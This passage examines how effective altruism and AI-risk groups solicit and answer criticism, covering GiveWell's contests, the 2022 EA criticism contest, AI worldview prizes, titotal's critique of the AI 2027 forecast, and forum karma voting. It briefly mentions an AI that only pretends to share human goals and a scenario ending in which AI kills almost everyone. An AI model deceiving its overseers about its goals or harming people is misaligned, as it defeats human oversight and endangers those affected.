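The critics had asked why GiveWell, after correcting one part of its analysis, could change a different part to keep the result plausible. Cohen's answer is mathematically sound, since a less surprising result needs a smaller discount. But the calculation depends on what GiveWell expected beforehand and on the equal weights, which Cohen called "highly subjective". An organisation with a strong enough prior belief could accept almost any criticism of its data and barely change its conclusions. However, GiveWell published the prior and the spreadsheets, so critics could see what to dispute next.

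The effect on grants was modest. In Lagos, Nigeria, the estimated value of one deworming programme fell from 9.9 to 8.9 times that of giving people cash, when GiveWell's bar for funding was 10 times. In most places the adjustment didn't decide whether a programme qualified.

It is also unclear how much of this the contest caused. The Happier Lives Institute was already replicating GiveWell's work, and GiveWell replied before the judges had announced any prizes. But the exchange helped inspire a second contest in late 2022, in which GiveWell paid for criticism of its own cost-effectiveness estimates. GiveWell gave the Happier Lives Institute $20,000 for prompting the idea, 20 times what the first contest's judges had awarded it. Including that payment, GiveWell spent about $120,000, almost exactly as much as the movement-wide contest, and received 49 entries compared with 341.

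A GiveWell researcher read all 49 entries, found 100 separate suggestions, and set up a dashboard to track whether GiveWell planned to act on each one and how urgent it was. The staff expected some money to move between programmes but didn't expect to add or remove any recommended charity. Bates's criticism also won an honourable mention in this contest, and another entry on uncertainty won a first prize. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* responded to several critics on this point. The staff thought they were already correcting for most of the problem by treating their data sceptically, but promised to do so more consistently and to test more often how much their results depended on particular assumptions.

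GiveWell didn't do everything its critics asked, but it gave them reasons, and in one case it made a change that anyone can look up. It was easy to criticise well because it had published a numerical model, its staff could change the numbers, and those numbers affected where money went. Cotra had also published a model, but other people had based their own beliefs and plans on it, and none of them had to explain what they would do if Lin was right.

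### Criticism that nobody had to answer

Gavin Leech, a judge who read 170 entries, found that most critics made the same points, some of which dated back to 2011. This could mean that EA ignored its critics, or that the critics hadn't read each other. Leech announced an "EA Bug Tracker" to help distinguish these explanations and keep valid criticisms in view. A bug tracker is a list that programmers use to record faults and who is fixing them. It is difficult to apply to a social movement because nobody has the authority to assign someone a fault such as "overconfident about priorities", or to declare it fixed.

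Sempere submitted a second criticism privately and shared it with the organisation concerned. The judges agreed to keep it private but encouraged him to report within 12 months on how the organisation had responded, or to publish the criticism if it hadn't dealt with his main claims. This arrangement gives the organisation time to respond without letting it bury the complaint. But Sempere was under no obligation to report back, and there is little public record of what followed from either his entry or the Bug Tracker.

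In another entry, Elizabeth van Nostrand argued that EA encouraged people to become vegan without warning them about nutrition. She then obtained a grant to follow up by testing members for deficiencies. In an early update, she had results for only one vegan, who had a deficiency. Leech, who had been vegan for ten years, was already persuaded that the movement had got its message wrong.

Leech also complained that the judges had "robbed" an essay called *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*, which fell just short of a prize. The essay, written by someone who had decided not to join EA, described what was off-putting about how the movement recruited people. Another judge said that it raised important problems that were hard to quantify. Members can't easily gather this kind of evidence themselves, because the recruiting didn't put them off.

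### The entry about Sam Bankman-Fried

One entrant argued that EA had failed to deal with its own conflicts of interest. The main example was Bankman-Fried, who was giving large sums to the movement and had pledged the rest of his fortune. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours had covered him very favourably. The entrant argued that a movement that depends on a few very rich people has an incentive to adopt opinions that suit them, and that friendship and prestige can have the same effect as money.

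The essay didn't win a prize. After the results, one of the judges listed it among the entries most worth reading, though he or she disagreed with some of its claims. The judge also noted that nobody seemed to have raised the issue on the forum before. FTX collapsed in November 2022, a few weeks after the judges announced the winners, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

A commenter on LessWrong later wrote that the contest had "utterly failed to do one iota of good" in stopping this disaster. That is too much to expect of an essay contest, since the entrants had no access to FTX's accounts and professional investors with far more to lose had also missed the fraud. The essay didn't allege fraud, and its points about conflicts of interest would have been just as correct if FTX had been an honest business.

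Hindsight also makes the judges look worse than they were. Among hundreds of warnings, one or two will seem prophetic after almost any disaster. The judges gave an honourable mention to a warning that the world was running short of energy, and if oil supplies had failed that winter, people might now praise their foresight.

The contest could reasonably have been expected to reveal that the movement depended heavily on one donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, and had few safeguards against flattering him. Anyone could see this from public information, and one entrant did. But the contest was badly suited to rewarding this criticism. Its organisers had warned against questioning individuals' motives, and the judges would have had to reward a warning about Bankman-Fried with his own money. A judge who worked for CEA could withdraw from judging a review of CEA, but every judge was giving away FTX's money.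 A $5,000 prize might not have changed anything, since the winning critics and their targets were free to ignore each other. Requiring 80,000 Hours to reply in public would probably have been more useful.

### Mowshowitz's case against the criteria

Before the deadline, the rationalist blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the organisers for offering real money but argued that they mostly wanted criticism from within EA's existing framework (*Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, 2022). He listed 21 assumptions that he thought they took for granted, and disagreed with most of them. The list included the claims that utilitarianism is correct, that people should plan their lives around their impact, and that it is good to convert others to the cause.

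In a close reading of the contest announcement, Mowshowitz asked why the judges would also look for seven virtues if the organisers wanted to reward changed minds. He argued that virtues that help to change minds don't need separate credit, and that any others get in the way. He compared the organisers to a teacher who takes off marks for the wrong margins. He also noticed that most of their description of the "critical" virtue was reassurance that entrants didn't have to disagree with anything.

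Mowshowitz's most persuasive complaint was about the word "constructive". People who find a serious problem often don't know how to solve it, and they may keep quiet if they think they need a solution. A red team's job is to find out where a plan will fail, not to repair it. The organisers said it was fine simply to point out a problem, but Mowshowitz thought readers would understand that it wasn't.

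The judges' comments partly support Mowshowitz's view. They repeatedly criticised entries for vague recommendations, and they thought one essay was weaker because its author offered no alternative to EA. But they still gave those entries prizes. They also gave $20,000 to Gloor, who rejected the usual way of thinking about which outcomes are best, and $1,000 to Mowshowitz, although many of them disagreed with him. Leech found only two errors in Mowshowitz's list of assumptions.

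A forum commenter later counted only four of the 31 winners as criticisms of effective altruism itself, meaning they might make a member think less of the movement or consider leaving. Together those four won $12,000, a tenth of the prize money. The count depends on a narrow definition that excludes Gloor's challenge to the movement's ethics and Sempere's review of $200 million in grants. It also doesn't show how many good fundamental criticisms the judges turned down. Leech thought many of the academic entries attacked a version of EA that was years out of date, and that some responded only to what the philosopher Peter Singer had written in 2009.

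One judge suspected that the more an author questioned EA's foundations, the less likely they were to recommend anything definite, because few people can both lay new foundations and work out their practical implications in one essay. If so, a contest that rewards practical advice will favour narrow criticism even if its judges are open-minded.

The criteria may also have discouraged people from entering. One commenter had wanted to write a fundamental critique but found the task overwhelming and doubted it would be welcome, citing Mowshowitz's post as a reason. His warning may therefore have discouraged one of the critics he most wanted to hear from. Another judge, a leftist who rejected consequentialism, was not surprised that EA's loudest online critics hadn't taken part, since someone who wants a movement to disappear has no reason to improve it.

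In a later comment, Mowshowitz called his post "largely a failed experiment". He still believed its main idea but didn't think it had changed minds, and said he wouldn't bother writing it again. He thought winning a lesser prize had "in a sense" proved his point. But he could have said the same if he had won nothing, so the prize is poor evidence for or against that point.

### Alexander's case for specific criticism

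The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander took almost the opposite view in *Criticism of Criticism of Criticism* (2022). He distinguished paradigmatic criticism, which challenges a group's basic assumptions, from specific criticism of a particular decision or claim. He thought powerful groups find paradigmatic criticism easier to accept, because it doesn't accuse anyone in particular of doing anything wrong. Many people think instead that these groups welcome specific criticism because it is harmless.

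His example was a 2019 meeting of the American Psychiatric Association, where speakers in session after session accused psychiatry of racism and other deep failings. He wrote that psychiatrists agree enthusiastically with such criticism and may even add their own stories, but get annoyed if someone asks why they prescribe esketamine for depression instead of ordinary ketamine. The question is minor and technical, but it implies that they personally are letting their patients down and ought to learn about an unfamiliar drug.

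Alexander compared an essay on EA's excessive individualism with Sempere's review of Open Philanthropy's criminal justice grants. The essay's conclusion was predictable and didn't require anyone to act. Sempere's review reached a conclusion that readers couldn't predict, made identifiable people look bad, and clearly implied that Open Philanthropy should have stopped the programme sooner. Readers thanked him politely, then argued about his mathematics and whether he had been unfair to individuals. Open Philanthropy had already ended the programme by then, so the review could at most help it act faster next time.

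Alexander's account explains how a group can enjoy being criticised, as Johnson's advisers enjoyed the company of "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". It also explains a weakness in the contest that Mowshowitz's account leaves out: the warning against criticising individuals discouraged the kind of criticism Alexander thought was most likely to sting. The conflict-of-interest essay was awkward because it named a donor and an organisation. It didn't challenge EA's foundations, since effective altruists already believed that money shouldn't distort people's judgement.

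Alexander's readers raised several good objections, which he answered in *Highlights From The Comments On Criticism Of Criticism Of Criticism*. Mowshowitz replied that the psychiatrists were only performing. He argued that someone who seriously questioned the whole of psychiatry at that conference would get funny looks, and people would find a way to ignore them. On this view, Alexander had shown only that general criticism is easy to make when it is fashionable.

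A reader who had studied development economics pointed out that general criticisms often summarise specific failures. When specialists complain that aid workers ignore local culture, they may have a particular World Bank project in Lesotho in mind, but they can't expect a forum audience to have read the same books. Alexander accepted this point, which suggests that judges should ask the author of a sweeping criticism for examples before dismissing it as vague.

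Alexander had also argued that new paradigms come from accumulated anomalies. Physicists knew that Newton's theory got Mercury's orbit slightly wrong, and Einstein's theory corrected it. If EA needed a new paradigm, he thought, it would come from a hundred complaints like Sempere's. Several readers replied that Einstein had worked mainly from thought experiments and dissatisfaction with the existing theory, and had used Mercury afterwards to convince other physicists. If so, a movement needs people who are unhappy with its basic ideas as well as people who check its calculations.

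Another reader compared the contest to a church that asks people to point out its sins but has cardinals judge the answers by the teachings of Jesus. Alexander replied that a new pastor who asks for criticism may just want to know if the hymns are off-key. He argued that the pastor would do nothing wrong by ignoring somewho says there is no God, as long as he has made clear what he wants to hear and has thought responsibly about God's existence at some point. This is a fair defence of a narrow contest, such as the one GiveWell ran on its cost-effectiveness estimates, but it works less well here because Vaintrob and colleagues explicitly welcomed broad criticisms of effective altruism and offered $100,000 for something that might change its course.

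### "EA judo" and slow changes of mind

The quantum physicist Michael Nielsen won a second prize for an essay explaining why he was not an effective altruist. In it he described "EA judo", a way of answering critics who point out that EA is failing to do the most good in some respect. The defender replies that the critic has just shown how to do more good, which is what EA is for.

This is often a good response. When GiveWell lowered its estimate for deworming, it used a criticism to do its job better, and the critics were delighted. But the response doesn't answer someone who thinks that "doing the most good" is the wrong aim, or that the movement's institutions can't be trusted to pursue it. If EA is only the question of how to do the most good, no discovery about charities, donors or AI could count against it. Critics usually mean the actual movement, which has leaders, funders and favourite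 causes, and could turn out to be doing harm.

Several judges found the phrase "EA judo" so useful that they kept using it after reading Nielsen's essay. Yet giving him a prize for helping EA understand its critics was itself rather like EA judo. Nielsen had suggested a second panel of judges who strongly opposed EA, perhaps united by some other ideology, and thought they might choose different winners. Such judges would also find it harder to treat an attack on the movement as friendly advice.

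Leech offered a different explanation for why the winners might not look like fundamental critiques, while admitting that weak judging was partly to blame. Leech argued that a fundamental challenge changes a reader's mind slowly. The reader pays slightly more attention the next time the problem comes up in their own life, and over about three years becomes a different person, by which time "no trace of the original post remains". Leech's favourite example was a 2012 argument between 80,000 Hours and some Marxists, after which the two sides ended up closer than anyone would have believed. Holden Karnofsky had likewise once thought that EA's core ideas were too solid to be worth arguing about, and later changed his mind.

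People's deepest beliefs probably often change like this. But if the process leaves no trace, a movement that is slowly absorbing its critics' ideas looks the same as one that has forgotten them. The organisers could have tested Leech's explanation by asking the judges to write down their views on some basic questions before reading the entries and again three years later.

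## Prizes and bounties for criticism of AI risk arguments

In September 2022 the Future Fund, which was also funding the criticism contest, published three of its beliefs about AI as probabilities and offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change them. Because the original probabilities were public, outsiders could see whether a winning entry had changed the judges' minds.

### The Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize

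Nick Beckstead, who announced the prize, wrote that the fund's interest in AI depended on difficult judgements that outsiders hadn't examined closely enough. AI might be a minor issue, it might deserve even more of the fund's attention, or the fund might be working on the wrong parts of the problem. Better answers could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars.

The probabilities concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Beckstead defined roughly as AI that could transform the economy as much as a machine able to do any human job for $25 an hour.

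| Claim | Stated probability | To win $500,000, move it to | To win $1.5 million, move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity loses control of it and loses its future or most of its potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | (no prize) |

These terms slightly favoured sceptics, who needed weaker evidence to win. A probability of 15 per cent means odds of 15 to 85. Reaching 7 per cent requires dividing those odds by 2.3, while reaching 35 per cent requires multiplying them by 3.1. For the $1.5 million prizes, the corresponding factors are 5.7 and 17.

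The fund also offered smaller prizes, including $200,000 for an analysis good enough to become the standard critique of one of its positions, even if the analysis didn't change the fund's numbers. But no large prize covered Beckstead's third possibility, that the fund was right to care about AI but wrong about which parts to work on.

Beckstead admitted that entrants might not trust people who had already spent tens of millions of dollars on the field to recognise a mistake. As a check, a panel of superforecasters would read some of the most popular entries and could award prizes the fund had withheld. This was sensible, but most superforecasters in FRI's tournament already thought extinction from AI very unlikely, so a sceptical essay that would have shaken Beckstead might not have changed a similar panel's views at all.

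The fund didn't plan to read every entry or explain its decisions, and it would rely partly on researchers it trusted to point out entries worth reading. An unknown critic's entry might therefore go unread unless one of those researchers recommended it.

FTX went bankrupt before the December deadline, so nobody found out how well any of this would work. The fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead added a note saying that the prizes would very probably never be paid.

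### Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest

Open Philanthropy took up the idea later that November, in Schukraft's *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2022). The contest that Open Philanthropy (2023) launched the following March had much smaller prizes, $225,000 in all, and set no thresholds. It asked for new considerations that could influence the funder's views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, named six winners from 135 entries:

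| Prize | Winner | Main claim or approach |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Financial markets don't expect transformative AI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Human evolution is no evidence that AI's abilities will suddenly outrun efforts to control it |
| $37,500 | David Wheaton | AI systems have less than a 1% chance, by default, of only pretending to share our goals |
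| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Estimates of AI catastrophe should start from comparable past events |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | AI that learns by imitating people probably poses no existential risk |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | Estimates of AI risk change when forecasters allow for uncertainty at each step |

The winners were all more sceptical of AI risk than the judges. Schukraft didn't find this surprising, since the contest was looking for challenges to Open Philanthropy's views. Marius Hobbhahn challenged those views from the other direction, arguing in his essay that transformative AI would come sooner than Cotra's report implied. The essay didn't win a prize, and one commenter regretted that it had attracted so little discussion. AI has since improved faster than most forecasters expected.

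When a reader asked how much Open Philanthropy had changed its mind, Schukraft replied that the organization had no single view, and that people shouldn't assume the winning entries had moved the judges' views "a ton". Another reader asked whether any entry had changed any judge's estimate. The announcement gives no before-and-after figures. According to the announcement, the judges sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected, so a prize doesn't show that the entry persuaded anyone.

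Zvi Mowshowitz thought this would waste a great deal of work, because readers didn't know which arguments the judges had found useful and so couldn't build on them. He was especially puzzled by the prize for the essay on markets. The essay argued that if investors expected AI to make everyone rich or kill everyone, they would have less reason to save, and real interest rates would rise. Since rates were low, it concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or the markets were wrong. Mowshowitz had already published a rebuttal but hadn't thought of entering it. Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, doubted that such expectations would raise interest rates, because hopes of huge returns might make people save more.

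Bates's essay combined people's estimates for each step on the way to a catastrophe, and Jaime Sevilla objected that it treated the steps as independent. Someone who is pessimistic about one step is usually pessimistic about the next, so multiplying group averages for each step can badly distort the total.

Another commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, worried that people would defer to Open Philanthropy's choice of winners. A prize for criticism can also create conformity if readers rely on the funder's judgment of which critics are worth reading.

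Outside the contest, Open Philanthropy gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) for its 2022 tournament, which Open Philanthropy called the best recent challenge to its own views on AI.

### What the authors of AI 2027 offered

In April 2025 the nonprofit AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a story in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence within a year. In one of its two endings, AI kills almost everyone. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content, and Scott Alexander made it more engaging.

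The AI Futures Project's *About Us* offers critics $100 for finding an error, $2,500 for writing a good alternative scenario, and at least $250 for changing the authors' minds about an important forecast, if the change would have led them to write a substantially different story.

They also offered bets. *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* reports a $100 bet with Diego Basch, who thinks AI won't reach the story's first big milestone by the end of 2028. But most of the offers depended on whether AI would take off in 2027 or 2028, and the authors didn't want to make the same bet repeatedly.

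Hundreds of people had read drafts, including the AI critic Gary Marcus, but some objections still went unspoken. Someone the team had interviewed early on later said that the title had seemed like a mistake, but that complaining hadn't seemed worth the trouble. A team member replied that they would probably have changed it.

### What titotal found

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, took apart the forecast behind the title. titotal is the pen name of a computational physicist who had meant to ignore AI 2027 but saw it keep spreading. The forecast was for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming task as well as the best engineer at a leading AI company, much faster and more cheaply.

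One of the forecast's two methods uses METR's "time horizon", the length of task that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a person would take. The forecast put the horizon for 80 per cent success at 15 minutes in early 2025, doubling every 4.5 months. It also assigned about a 40 per cent probability to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

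On that curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before: 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.65, and so on. Together they never add up to more than 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite in under four years, whatever its starting value.

The first n doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. If the goal is a task that takes a person a month, or about 167 working hours, an AI that starts with a time horizon of 15 minutes needs 9.4 doublings, which take 28 months. An AI that starts at 15 nanoseconds needs another 36 doublings, but the total is only 45 months. Starting with a time horizon 60 billion times shorter would therefore delay the AI by less than a year and a half. With a constant doubling time, the delay would be more than 13 years.

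Peter Johnson, another critic, had already tried the 15-nanosecond start in the authors' simulation, and the most likely date it gave for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026. The authors replied that nobody should apply the curve to such a primitive system, because their reasons for expecting faster doublings only hold for longer tasks. That is a fair answer to the extreme case, but it doesn't explain why the speed-up should be 10 per cent, a number that strongly affects the result and that the original model treated as certain.

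titotal found several other problems:

- Run backwards, the model implied that AI research was 66 per cent faster in 2025 than in 2022. One of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools made it only 3 to 30 per cent faster.
- A graph that the authors had shared as an illustration of their forecast didn't come from the model.
- In the authors' second, preferred method, they fitted a curve to scores on a test of AI research skills, but the simulation didn't use it. The forecasters entered their own dates instead.
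- Another simple curve fitted METR's data about as well, and gave a time horizon of a few months in 2030 where the superexponential curve gave infinity.

The critique also contained a mistake. titotal said the authors had left a parameter out of their write-up, then found it there and apologised.

titotal refused to offer a better forecast, and objected above all to people making life decisions on the basis of this one. A commenter, Ben West, asked which model they should use instead. Gregory Lewis, the critic of double crux, answered that titotal's point was narrower: the work gave no good reason to believe in AI 2027 to anyone who didn't already. A critic can establish that without knowing when AGI will arrive.

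### How the authors answered

Lifland replied the same day. He conceded several mistakes, promised titotal $500, and said that the critique wouldn't significantly move the authors' overall median. He later edited the comment to say that it plausibly would.

The AI Futures Project's full reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, came about six months later. It accepted that the model had "a few outright errors" but not that the model was bad. The mismatch with 2022 came largely from a bug, and fixing it delayed the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder by nine months. After all the corrections prompted by titotal and Johnson, and a few small ones the project found itself, the median under Lifland's assumptions moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 per cent. Johnson also received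 $500.

The authors concluded instead that they should have given the superexponential curve more weight. They argued that an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite time horizon, which it can't reach in a finite number of steady doublings. titotal had called this kind of argument weak. It does support some eventual speedup, but gives little indication of when that would begin.

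titotal's critique earned $1,000 and led to a published correction of 27 months. The money probably had little to do with it, since titotal wrote the critique, which was almost as long as the original document, out of irritation at the document's popularity. The correction was possible because the code was public. Hundreds of people had reviewed the text, but the bug was found only when someone ran the simulation backwards.

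### Changes from criticism and changes from new evidence

Correcting a model doesn't necessarily change anyone's mind. In the language of double crux, the AI 2027 timelines model wasn't much of a crux for either Kokotajlo or Lifland. Kokotajlo had expected AGI in 2027 when the team began writing, and they set the story's dates accordingly. In an interview, AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the model was mainly an explanation of the authors' reasoning, and that moving the story by a year or two would have been a lot of work. Lifland had favoured 2030 for the superhuman coder from the start, later than the model's result, partly to allow for undiscovered mistakes.

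The authors gave these reasons for their later changes:

| Period | Change | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Lifland's AGI median moves from 2031 to 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down |
| During 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation slips to late 2029 | Better models, and slightly slower progress than expected |
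| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo's moves back to mid-2028, and Lifland's moves by a similar amount | Faster growth in time horizons, and impressive coding agents |
| Later in 2026 | Forecasts become slightly earlier | New methods and data |

Criticism clearly contributed to the first change and probably to the second, though nobody can say how much. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, attributed an early move by Kokotajlo from 2027 to 2028 to events since publication. The third change came from new evidence. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports the new dates. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) gives the reasons: METR's time horizon was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of how capable an AI would need to be.

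New evidence therefore reversed much of the delay in the forecast within a few months. The critics were still right about the bug, which was an error regardless of how fast AI improved. But anyone who judged the critique only by whether it made the forecast more accurate might now undervalue it.

Criticism may have had a more lasting effect on the authors' methods. In the later update, the AI Futures Project listed "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from time horizons, including the disagreement about superexponential growth that titotal and Johnson had pressed. The authors now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, though they don't credit the critics for the switch.

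Kokotajlo's version of the new method is simple enough to check by hand. He estimates that AI makes programmers twice as fast, a gain of 1. Full automation would make them 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months at five months per doubling. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would shorten the wait to 15 months. Kokotajlo says he chose the longer doubling time partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher he respects. Readers can therefore see that his estimate is not entirely independent, and roughly how much the deference affects it.

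He was also struck that forecasts based on time horizons, programmers' speed and company revenue gave nearly the same date "independently". The forecasts use different data, but he chose the assumptions for all three. The authors admit they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed what they already thought.

### Outside forecasters

Before publication, the AI Futures Project had also arranged for criticism from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, whose forecasters studied and adapted the timelines models. They concluded that research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention would delay a superhuman coder until about 2032. The project published this estimate beside its own.

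During 2025 the authors' forecast moved towards FutureSearch's date, then away again in early 2026. FutureSearch's forecast moved only from 2032 to 2031. Its forecasters had worked from the same models and relied heavily on the same METR data, so they were better placed to question the authors' assumptions than to question the framework. Still, readers could see from the first day that informed people had looked at the same material and expected a date about five years later than the story's.

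### Who judges, who replies and what earns the money

| | Future Fund | Open Philanthropy | AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | The fund, with superforecasters as a check | Its own staff | The authors |
| Starting beliefs | Three probabilities | None in the results announcement | Forecasts, model and code |
| What earned money | Mainly large changes in the probabilities | The best challenges, persuasive or not | Errors, and changes to important forecasts |
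| Reply to critics | No explanations of individual decisions | Brief comments on the winners as a group | Point-by-point public reply |
| Reported change | None, because the fund collapsed | No figures | Median of one model 27 months later |

A funder that pays only for arguments that change its own mind has a financial incentive to remain unpersuaded. The Future Fund would have saved $500,000 by finding an argument slightly less convincing. Open Philanthropy avoided this problem by committing its prize money in advance, whether or not its judges were persuaded, but the judges didn't have to show that they had been. A funder could guarantee the prizes and also publish each judge's estimates from before and after reading the entries.

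AI 2027 avoided the problem in another way, by paying for errors separately from conclusions. Lifland promised titotal the $500 while still believing that the median would hardly move. If the payment had depended on a change in the median, titotal would have had to wait for Lifland to change his mind, and Lifland would have had a small financial reason not to.

None of the three schemes obliged the judges to answer a critic in detail. titotal got an answer partly because the critique was popular and the authors had invited debate. An equally good critique from an unknown reader might have gone unanswered. GiveWell's tracking of every suggestion it received is a better model, although this is much easier with 49 entries than with several hundred.

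Errors in code are also unusually easy to settle. Beckstead's 15 per cent can't be corrected in the same way, because he reached it by reading and weighing other people's arguments. For beliefs like that, a funder could say beforehand which premises matter most and roughly how far its estimate would move if one of them failed. Beckstead came close to this when he wrote that he would probably update if someone changed his mind about the premises of a report by Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, but he didn't say by how much.

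## Forum voting and anonymous posting

titotal's critique of AI 2027 got a detailed answer partly because so many people had read it. On the forums where most of these arguments take place, readers' votes help to decide which criticisms get that much attention. LessWrong, the EA Forum and the Alignment Forum (a site for technical safety research) run on the same software, so they reward and punish disagreement in similar ways.

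### Karma and the weight of a vote

Readers can vote a post or comment up or down. The total, called karma, affects how prominently the site displays it, and the site hides comments that fall far enough below zero. Authors collect karma from other people's votes, and the more they have, the more their own votes count. Anyone can cast either a normal vote or a strong one:

| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
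|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

One purpose of this system was to stop a rush of new users from swamping LessWrong's culture. A commenter on *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum* was alarmed that insiders could have 16 times the voting power of outsiders. In practice the gap was smaller, because nobody on the EA Forum had even 25,000 karma at the time, which limited strong votes to 9 points. But people can gain influence quickly. In *Revisiting the karma system*, a user with fewer than a dozen top-level posts reported that their strong vote was worth 5 points and would soon be worth 6.

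In *Poll*, Howard (2025) asked EA Forum users whether vote strength should depend on karma. Howard worried that it could lead to groupthink, because people with popular views earn karma and then use their stronger votes to reward the same views.

One commenter, Knight Lee, imagined 67 people who always upvote each other and 33 rivals who do the same. If everyone's votes counted equally, the larger group's comments would score about twice as much. If vote strength rose in proportion to karma, the ratio would keep doubling, to four, eight and sixteen. Actual vote strength rises much more slowly with karma. If members of the larger group have 5,000 karma each and their rivals have 2,500, their strong votes are worth 8 and 7 points, so the ratio is 67 × 8 to 33 × 7, or about 2.3. The feedback between karma and vote strength is therefore weak, and most of the larger group's advantage comes from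 its size.

A few strong votes can do more damage to a single comment. Another commenter, Jason, gave an example in which nine people cast normal upvotes worth 2 points each and three people cast strong downvotes worth 9, 8 and 7. The comment ends up at −6, although three quarters of the voters upvoted it. Jason suggested that the site should count at most a third of the votes on each side as strong when determining whether to hide a comment. The three downvotes would then count as 9, 2 and 2, and the comment would score +5.

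Several people defended the current system. Toby Tremlett thought karma was a fairly good guide to a user's judgement, and usually agreed when users voted a post below zero. Neel Nanda argued that a post changes the community's direction by being persuasive, so extra karma for a weak post achieves little. He guessed that the penalty for dissent was minor in practice.

After Bob Jacobs argued against claims about race and genetics, he found that people had also downvoted his older work, which reduced the weight of his own votes. The forum forbids retaliatory voting, but its administrators look up who cast a vote only when they suspect abuse. Jacobs largely stopped using the forum, and pointed out that a poll held there would miss others who had left because of the karma system.

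### Agreement votes

In 2022 LessWrong and then the EA Forum added a second vote to comments. Readers can now vote separately on whether a comment is worth reading and whether they agree with it. Agreement votes don't affect the author's karma or comment order.

Suppose someone comments that a popular AI safety training programme should close because it mostly supplies staff to the companies building dangerous AI. The comment is careful and cites evidence, but most readers think it is wrong. Eighteen of them vote, each with a normal vote worth 2 points:

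| Readers | Karma vote | Agreement vote |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Up | Agree |
| 9 | Up | Disagree |
| 4 | Down | Disagree |

The comment earns (14 − 4) × 2 = 20 karma and has an agreement score of (5 − 13) × 2 = −16. It stays near the top of the page, and its author can see that readers valued the argument but weren't convinced.

With only one vote, the comment's score would depend on the nine readers who liked it but disagreed with it. It would still score 20 if they all voted on quality, and 2 if they didn't vote. If they voted on whether it was right, it would score −16 and probably disappear from view. One LessWrong user said their votes used to reflect roughly the product of how glad they were to see a comment and how much they agreed with it. If many people voted that way, their votes heavily penalized unpopular arguments.

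When the EA Forum announced the change, Guy Raveh commented that he couldn't imagine wanting more people to see something he strongly disagreed with. Other users replied that his own comment was a good example, since it was a sensible argument for a view they didn't share.

When the forums introduced the second vote, it applied to comments but not to posts, where people publish most long critiques. It also doesn't stop heavy voters from burying a comment. If two of the four readers who disliked the comment about the training programme had used strong votes worth 9 points each, its karma would have fallen from 20 to 6.

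Clicking "disagree" is also easier than writing a reply. One LessWrong user liked the old system because it gave people who disagreed a reason to work out why and say so. A dissenter who gets an agreement score of −16 and no replies doesn't learn which part of the argument people reject.

### What the scores show

There is little data on how dissenting comments fare in these votes. *Overall karma vs agreement karma*, an informal look at EA Forum comments from 2022, found a strong relationship between the two scores but covered few comments. Readers suggested that people may overrate comments they agree with, that true comments may tend to be both useful and widely accepted, or that popular discussions may attract more votes of both kinds. Only the first explanation would be a problem for dissenters, and the data can't distinguish between the three.

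One reader of that analysis noticed that all the comments with the highest agreement scores defended someone, usually one of EA's leaders, against questions or criticism. That might mean the criticism was weak, or that the most committed members both defend the leaders and have the strongest votes. Another reader asked how many people had voted for these comments, since a high score can come from a small group.

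Critical posts can score well. *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*, which just missed a prize in the 2022 contest, has 595 points on the EA Forum's index page *Criticism of the effective altruism community*. But this doesn't show that the forum favours critics. *Forum karma overrates some posts* argues that posts about the community get more karma than specialised ones because everyone has an opinion on the subject. A technical objection to an AI safety agenda might interest only thirty readers, and would score poorly even if they all thought it was excellent. One commenter replied that calling community posts overrated was itself a way to dismiss criticism, especially without examples.

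*Getting a feel for changes of karma and controversy* scored EA Forum posts using Reddit's controversy formula, which gives high scores to posts with many votes split evenly between up and down. Most scored low. Readers may have been generous to views they disliked, but authors who expected a hostile reception may also have posted less.

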